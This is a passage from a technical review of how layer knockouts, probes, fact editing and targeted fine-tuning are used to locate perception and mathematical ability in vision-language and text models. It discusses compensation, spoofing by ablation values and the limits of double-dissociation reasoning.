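Training the counting layers improved counting by 4.6 points, while training the other layers improved it by 1.0. Both sets had 0.9% of the model's parameters to train, though the match is probably approximate because there are 12 counting layers and 16 others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.2 and 2.2 points, even though the other layers had more than twice as many trainable parameters. These comparisons are the best evidence among these experiments that a layer profile can predict where training will help.

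The results across the four tasks are also some evidence that the counting layers are not simply better places to train. In both models, performance on the distance task improved slightly more when Shi and colleagues trained the other layers. This fits their independent evidence that the model answers many distance questions from regularities in language. However, the difference is only 0.3 points in the larger model, and they report no error bars.

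The advantage over training every layer is less clear. Shi and colleagues give average CV-Bench scores of 85.0 for the counting layers and 84.4 for all layers, but the plain averages of the four parts differ by only 0.05 points, so the result depends on how they weighted the parts. The other benchmarks favour the counting layers by 0.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1 in the smaller one. Matching full training with half the trainable parameters is useful in practice, but it doesn't require the layers to be specialized, since a random selection of 12 layers might have done as well.

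The counting layers are also mostly in the middle of the model, while the other layers are mostly at its two ends. The counting layers include layers 20 to 23, where the same model reads text. A stronger test would be to train the counting layers on a different skill, such as drawing boxes around objects, and see whether they lose their advantage.

### Do chosen layers beat random ones?

Two studies of text models compared chosen layers with random ones, and neither found a clear benefit from choosing the layers. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small language model, on three kinds of question, then copied the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs from the fine-tuned model into the original as both processed the same text. On multiple-choice and biomedical questions, five of the 408 components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the probability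 of the correct answer. The improvement was more spread out on GSM8K, where sixteen components recovered 69% of it.

Asiaee next trained adapters with the same number of parameters in layers chosen by this method, in random layers and in all layers, and measured the average negative log-probability of the correct solution (lower is better). On GSM8K, this fell from 2.173 to 1.310 with the chosen layers, 1.278 with random layers and 1.227 with all layers. Choosing layers by where the mathematical improvement appeared was thus slightly worse than choosing at random. On the other two tasks, the chosen layers did better than random ones, but by less than the variation between training runs.

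The test was not ideal because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads, although MLPs were among the most important components. Pythia-410M is also too weak to solve many of the problems, getting 2.0% of GSM8K right before fine-tuning and 3.5% after. The other study, *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on scheduling problems with adapters in 8 of its 36 layers. The model reached 39.8% accuracy with adapters in layers selected for their activity and 40.7% with adapters in random layers, a difference well within the error.

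For vision, training layers spread through the model seems to work better than training a single block. *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training* (2024) fine-tuned 8 of the 32 layers of Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, a VLM built, like LLaVA-NeXT, on LLaMA 3. Training eight evenly spaced layers gave better overall results than training the first eight, the last eight or either block of eight in between, and came close to training all 32. If learning to process images mainly required changing the early layers, training the first eight should have worked best.

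Position can still matter. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of material. For facts, accuracy on direct and reworded questions was 32.4% with early adapters, 52.1% with late ones and 89.6% with adapters in all layers. On questions that required applying a fact in a new way, it was 20.4%, 63.1% and 82.0%. Late adapters beat early ones on these questions in all five models they tested. For multi-step procedures, adapters in the middle quarter transferred best of the three.

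The result for facts is the opposite of what one would expect if world knowledge sat in the early layers and new knowledge had to be stored in the same place. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution against reading their results as a map of modules, because the network transforms and reuses information throughout. Differences between models explained 34% of the variation in the results, more than the 25% explained by differences between the five kinds of material.

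### Locating a fact and editing it

The assumption that one should change a model where it stores something had already failed a direct test in 2023. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a text model with 28 layers, and located each by causal tracing, the method that Basu and colleagues later used on LLaVA. They then used ROME, which edits one matrix in a single MLP, to replace each fact with a false one. For example, they made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success by

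rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it.

At layer 6, the usual place for edits to stored facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if edits work best where a fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

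Those percentages may exaggerate the failure. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and most of it probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The result also held when they located facts by setting internal states to zero, which is closer to the knockouts used on VLMs.

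Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the running vector. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model carries a fact, while editing tests where a change can alter the model's answer.

The same distinction between where a model stores an ability and where one can be added applies to Basu and colleagues' edits in LLaVA's early MLPs, and to mathematics. If the gain from merging LLaVA with Dart-Math depends on the later layers, those layers may just be a good place to add something new. A failed transplant does not rule out storage in the moved layers, since the receiving model may lack other parts that the ability needs.

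## What a fall in accuracy can and cannot show about storage

Chen and colleagues write that perception and reasoning "occupy distinct regions" of LLaVA's parameters. This is a claim about storage, but their evidence is a set of falls in accuracy. Several different facts about a layer could produce the same fall, and each requires a different kind of experiment to test.

### Needed, sufficient, storing or passing on

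Suppose a model gives the right volume for the measuring cup, but gets it wrong when a researcher skips layer 10. This shows that the model needs layer 10 to answer this question when nothing replaces it. It doesn't show that layer 10 could do the same job in another model, or that its weights store anything about cups or numbers. The layer may only pass along what earlier layers computed.

| Claim about a layer | Experiment that tests it | What stays open |
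|---|---|---|
| The model needs it under this intervention | Zeroing, uniform filling or skipping | What the layer does, and whether a gentler replacement would do less harm |
| It is enough by itself | Moving only this layer into a model that lacks the ability, or disabling everything else | How much the rest of the receiving model supplied |
| It stores the ability | Replacing its weights with those of a donor that lacks only this ability | Whether other layers store it too |
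| It passes on what other layers computed | Swapping or copying running vectors, or blocking attention | How the earlier layers produced the information |

A model can need a layer for a task without storing the knowledge for that task there. In Llama, for example, if layer 15 is critical for arithmetic because it carries the numbers in a sum to the last token, the knowledge of how to add them could be stored entirely in later layers.

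Storage is the hardest claim to test because it concerns what training put into the weights. Donor replacement comes closest to testing it, but no available donor lacks only one ability. LLaMA differs from LLaVA in its style of answering and in how its first layers process image tokens, as well as in visual ability. A layer's weights may also have changed during training only because an earlier layer's output changed. Replacing such a layer would lower accuracy even though it stores nothing new about images.

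### A model that sees and then calculates

The choice of task can distort a profile even when the knockout is clean. Suppose a model has two stages whose successes are independent: seeing, which succeeds on 90% of pictures, and calculating, which succeeds on 40% of problems. General VQA needs only seeing, so the model scores 90%. Math VQA needs both, so it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The same problems written in words need only calculating, so it scores 40%.

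| State of the model | General VQA | Math VQA | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 36% | 40% |
| Seeing cut from 90% to 30% | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| Calculating cut from 40% to 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% |

If seeing happened in the early layers, knocking them out would take 60 points off General VQA and 24 off Math VQA. Both scores would fall by two thirds, but Math VQA would lose fewer points because the model was already failing most of the calculations. The profiles, measured in points, would therefore wrongly suggest that early layers are vital to everything but matter less to mathematics.

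Uniform filling produced a similar pattern in LLaVA. The smaller loss on Math VQA doesn't have to mean, as Chen and colleagues suggest, that weak mathematical ability makes the model less sensitive to damage. In the two-stage model, weak calculation only shrinks the loss in points. If the knockout had removed the same share of both scores, Math VQA would have lost 12.3 points instead of 10, a difference of about 12 questions. (An allowance for lucky guesses would change the estimate and could even reverse it.)

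The stage that both tasks share may not be visual perception, because every question also requires the model to understand the wording and produce a coherent answer. Damage to either of these abilities would lower both scores in the same way. Text-only math problems help distinguish a loss of perception from a loss of reading, because only the latter should lower accuracy on them.

When successes multiply, ratios are more useful than differences. Let s and c be the success rates for seeing and calculating before the damage, and s′ and c′ the rates after it. Then

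General VQA after / General VQA before = s′ / s

Math VQA after / Math VQA before = (s′ / s) × (c′ / c)

Dividing the second ratio by the first leaves c′ / c, the change in calculating alone. This gives the improvement in calculating needed to explain the donor replacement, where putting LLaMA's modules into LLaVA lowered General VQA but raised Math VQA. If a replacement reduced seeing by a tenth, calculating would have to improve by more than 11% for Math VQA to rise, which is a lot to expect from restoring one module. It may be more likely that LLaVA was answering many of the mathematical questions without much help from the picture, in which case the two-stage model doesn't fit them.

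### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they infer how the mind is organised from brain injuries. If a patient reads badly but speaks well, reading may depend on a region of its own, or it may be the harder task and suffer first from any injury. They therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage at A harms task 1 more than task 2, and damage at B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results, because the harder task should suffer more wherever the damage is.

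Neither a single layer profile nor two profiles from different kinds of damage can provide this evidence. In the two-stage model, General VQA and mathematics in words form a perfect double dissociation. General VQA and Math VQA seem to form one when losses are measured in points. Damage to seeing lowers General VQA by 60 points and Math VQA by 24, while the other kind of damage lowers them by 0 and 27. But damage to seeing removes the same share of each starting score. The two halves of MathVista are therefore a poor pair for this test, because a loss of seeing will lower Math VQA scores if the questions need the picture.

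Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has a separate module for each task. The best-known counterexample is Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. *Commentary on Thomas* describes how Plaut trained a single network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. The network had feed-forward connections, which carry activity from input to output, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections impaired performance on abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired performance on concrete words more, although the network had no module for either kind of word. Chance also played a part, since random damage to either set of connections could produce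 either deficit.

Plaut's dissociation did reflect a real difference between the two sets of connections, but naming each set after the words most impaired by damage to it would be a mistake. Labelling the late layers of a VLM as mathematical could be the same mistake if mathematical answers depend on those layers because the answers are long and have to be exact.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. It attributes them to the tails of a bell curve, since some random injuries happen to hurt one task unusually badly and others the other task. A researcher who searches 32 layers for the one that most affects vision and the one that most affects mathematics is also selecting extreme results. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system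 and argues that, even when a system is modular, double dissociations typically won't reveal its modules. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

A study of a machine that engineers understand completely gives reason for caution about lesion results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors, so the few hundred others seem to have stopped only one or two games.

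A chip's transistors implement simple functions such as adding two bits, and some games happen to need a particular transistor that others don't. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Like a game, a Math VQA question requires several functions. Answering one takes reading, recognition, planning, arithmetic and writing, so a layer that matters for Math VQA could serve any of them.

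### Whether the VLM evidence contains a double dissociation

The two halves of the headline claim don't form a double dissociation, because they come from separate donor replacements that differ in the damaged model, the donor and the size of the weight change. In the perception experiment, Math VQA improved, so no damage in that experiment harmed mathematics more than perception. Uniform filling did test both tasks on one model with the same damage, but accuracy on both fell most when the damage was in the early-to-middle layers.

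The profiles that Li and colleagues computed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a similar defect, because they used token swapping for perception and layer skipping for reasoning. They reasonably argue that token swapping can't locate reasoning, because reasoning has no marked input to swap. But layer skipping works on any task, so skipping the same 28 layers while the model answers visual questions would supply the missing layer-skipping profile for perception.

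Shi and colleagues used one intervention on one model and found separate peaks for grounding and for reading text. This supports a double dissociation within vision more directly than anything in the VLM studies supports one between seeing and mathematics.

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of suppressing selected attention heads with that of suppressing an equal number of random ones, a control that layer studies usually lack. To select the heads, they broke questions about spatial scenes into 3,759 smaller ones and labelled each with the functions it needs, such as spatial perception or knowledge recall. They then trained a classifier on the heads' outputs to find the heads associated with each function. On spatial perception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.7% with the selected heads suppressed, compared with 80.0% with random heads suppressed.

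The main comparison tests each group of heads only on questions about its own function, so it can't show whether the "spatial" heads matter any less for recalling facts, which a double dissociation would require. The control, which removes random heads, is also suspicious. In four models, its spatial perception scores match, to two decimal places, the scores the paper lists elsewhere for the unaltered model. Removing random heads may have had no effect, but more likely one set of scores is mislabeled.

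A very large fall in accuracy can be hard to interpret. In another test, Ma and colleagues suppressed the spatial heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its score on VSR fell from 62.5% to 21.8%. VSR asks whether a statement about a picture is true or false, so a model that had lost only its ability to judge spatial relations should still get about half right. A score of 21.8% suggests that the model often stopped giving usable answers.

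### When later layers make up for the damage

A small fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because later layers can partly make up for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) first studied this effect at the level of whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter text model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let every later layer respond.

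For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal takes away the layer's own contribution and may disrupt later ones as well. In one example, when the researchers disabled the attention module of layer 18, the attention module of layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the knockout. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a module that contributes 10 units would appear to contribute only about 3.

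McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads, but it doesn't require a special response to damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an early component adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the later component hasn't learned to replace the early one.

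Newer measurements favour this second account. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the activity of these core neurons gradually, where earlier studies had removed components outright. Their scale, λ, runs from +1 (the normal value for the statement) through 0 (halfway between the true and the false version) to −1 (the value for the opposite version). For each later component r they measured its contribution to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

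E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

A backup component's contribution should stay flat until the core signal gets weak enough and then rise, while the contribution of a component that always opposes the core neurons should change steadily. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ_r that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component opposes the core signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation releases opposition already present in the intact model. They tested only true-or-false verdicts at a single token and chose components connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the share of opposing components may be quite different in other tasks.

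On either account, a small v_i means that the model loses little overall when layer i is knocked out, but the layer may still contribute a lot in the intact model. This may partly explain the flat profile on trivia questions. Accuracy further obscures the layer's contribution, because an answer changes only when another token becomes more likely than the leading one.

Compensation also depends on position, since only later layers can compensate for the damage. The critical layer for mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 23, has four layers after it. That could make it look more important than a middle layer with the same function, but it can't be the whole explanation, because layers 24 to 26 have even fewer layers after them and removing them does less harm. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in a text-only model had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so removing them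 does harm through later layers. A similar pattern in a VLM would make early layers look important whether or not they did anything special for images.

### When the replacement does the damage

The opposite error makes a layer look more important than it is, because later layers receive whatever replaces its output as information, even a zero. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, zero can be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. The neutral point is 3 (λ = 0), and the false version is at λ = −1. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it at λ = −3, three times as far from neutral as the false version. An intervention meant to remove the neuron's signal therefore replaces it with a strong signal for "false".

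*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this spoofing and separates it from deletion, the information loss that an experimenter wants to measure. Resampling keeps the values realistic but can still spoof, because the inserted output carries information about a different question. If that question is about a cup that holds 500 millilitres, the model may answer 500.

The proposed remedy is to search for the least harmful constant. For a component A and a task, optimal ablation replaces A's output by

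a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the altered model's predictions and the intact model's

A constant contains no information about the individual question, so substituting one removes all of that information. No other replacement that ignores the question can do less harm on average than the best constant, a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average harm can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. If such a replacement does more harm than a*, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

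The difference can be very large. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2-small, an early text model, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling it. If zeroing such a component raised the loss by 0.90, about 0.80 of that would come from the zero itself and 0.10 from the missing information.

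Zeroing doesn't seem to exaggerate the importance of every layer equally, so it could distort the shape of a layer profile. The study also used a more careful reference method that changed only the names in the sentence. The reference method's ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeroing, 0.83 with the ranking from mean outputs, and 0.91 with the ranking from optimal constants. Zeroing can therefore rank the wrong components as most important.

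*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's internal workings, finds the constants by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It stops early if the loss on separate validation questions no longer improves. This extra computation is manageable for the 28 or 32 layers of a VLM. The method would be harder to apply to worked solutions than to single-token answers, because the same constant might not suit every position in a long text.

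Compensation and spoofing push the result in opposite directions. Roughly,

measured fall = loss of the layer's information − compensation + harm from the replacement

A layer profile reports only the total, so two layers with the same v_i may have very different values for the three parts.

### Reading the layers without damaging them

A probe avoids both problems because it leaves the model intact. It is a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from the running vectors of one layer. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained one for every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The models saw photographs of dogs and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the image showed an animal. The probes were trained to predict the dog's breed from the vector at the last token of the prompt.

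After training, Yu and Lee kept the probes fixed and changed the question. They replaced "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature", which leaves the answer the same. They replaced "animal" with "plane", which makes the answer "no". They also asked for 1 or 0 in place of yes or no. If a small change of wording makes a layer's probe fail, the last token's vector at that layer must depend on the wording. From these results they divide LLaVA-1.5 into four stages:

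| Layers | What happened to the probes | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Accuracy was fairly stable under changes of wording | Visual grounding |
| 5–11 | Small changes of wording lowered accuracy | Combining the picture with the question |
| 12–15 | Accuracy rose when the model had to answer 1 or 0 | Deciding on the answer |
| 16 onwards | Accuracy fell again when the answer format differed | Formatting the answer |

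LLaVA-NeXT behaved much like LLaVA-1.5. In Qwen2-VL, grounding ended after the first layer, and the stage Yu and Lee call semantic reasoning was longer, running from about layer 10 to layer 20.

The "reasoning" here is a yes-or-no judgement about whether a photograph of a dog shows an animal, which most people would call perception. It involves no numbers and no steps, so the result is weaker evidence for an order from perception to reasoning than it first appears. In LLaVA-1.5, the decision stage also ends at a relative depth of about 0.47, so it offers little support for the claim that mathematics takes place in the last layers.

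The evidence for a decision is also indirect. The right answer to the original question was "yes" for every photograph, so the probes could not learn to tell one decision from another. They identified breeds throughout, and Yu and Lee infer the decision from changes in their accuracy. A fixed probe can fail even when the vectors still encode the breed. If replacing "show" with "feature" shifts all the vectors in some direction, the boundaries of a classifier trained on "show" will be in the wrong places, but a classifier trained on "feature" might be as accurate as before. This could account for some of the drop of roughly 40% that Yu and Lee found at layer 13 after changing only the verb.

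Another weakness in the evidence for the stage called visual grounding is that the probes read only the last token, while nearly all of the visual information in the first layers is in the image tokens. If little of that information has reached the last token by layer 4, accuracy will be low whatever the wording and can't fall much further. Stable accuracy would then show that grounding has hardly begun at the last token, but it would be little evidence of what the layers do to the image tokens.

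Probes can also find information that the model doesn't use. A classifier might identify a spaniel from vectors that no later layer uses to determine the breed, since the question about animals doesn't require it. But a linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form, which an MLP could still extract.

The stage labels don't apply to other tasks either. According to Yu and Lee, LLaVA-1.5 is formatting its answer from layer 16 onwards. But when Shi and colleagues removed its image tokens, they found that it still extracts text from the image between layers 16 and 23. Much earlier layers are presumably enough to detect whether a photograph contains an animal.

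### What a convincing experiment would include

The test should use one model, one kind of knockout and three versions of the same problem. For the measuring cup, the first version would ask for the number at the top mark, which requires reading but no calculation. The second would describe the marks in words and ask for the volume. The third would show the picture and ask for the volume. Li and colleagues do something similar when they replace a picture with a black image and a written description. A researcher could then estimate accuracy at reading the picture and at calculating separately, and check whether the product of the two predicts accuracy on the full problem. The answers should be short, because one slip can spoil a long solution.

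The researcher should then knock out every layer in the same way on every version. The results would support separate regions if some layers mattered more for reading the mark and others mattered more for the calculation in words, both in points and as a share of the starting score. This pattern should remain when the researcher replaces the layers' outputs with means, resampled values or optimal constants. If it appears only with zeros, the zeros are probably causing it.

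Recording the score of the correct token would reveal damage too small to change the answer. Knocking out layers in pairs would reveal some of the compensation, because removing two layers that compensate for each other does more harm than the two separate knockouts combined. For donor replacements, adding random changes of the same size to the same weights would be a useful control, since any change to an early layer may do harm. To test more than whether a layer is necessary, the researcher could restore the missing layer's normal output at a single token and see whether the right answer returns. If it returns only when the output is restored at the last token, the layer contributes to the answer at that token.

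The number of questions matters as well. Suppose a researcher compares two layers on two tasks with 500 questions each, and the two damaged models get different marks on 20% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between the tasks is then about

√(0.2 / 500 + 0.2 / 500) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, so a crossing has to be larger than about 5.6 points to be convincing. That assumes the researcher chose the two layers in advance. If the layers come from a search through the whole profile, they need a fresh set of questions, and a second model would show whether the crossing belongs to VLMs in general or to one set of weights.
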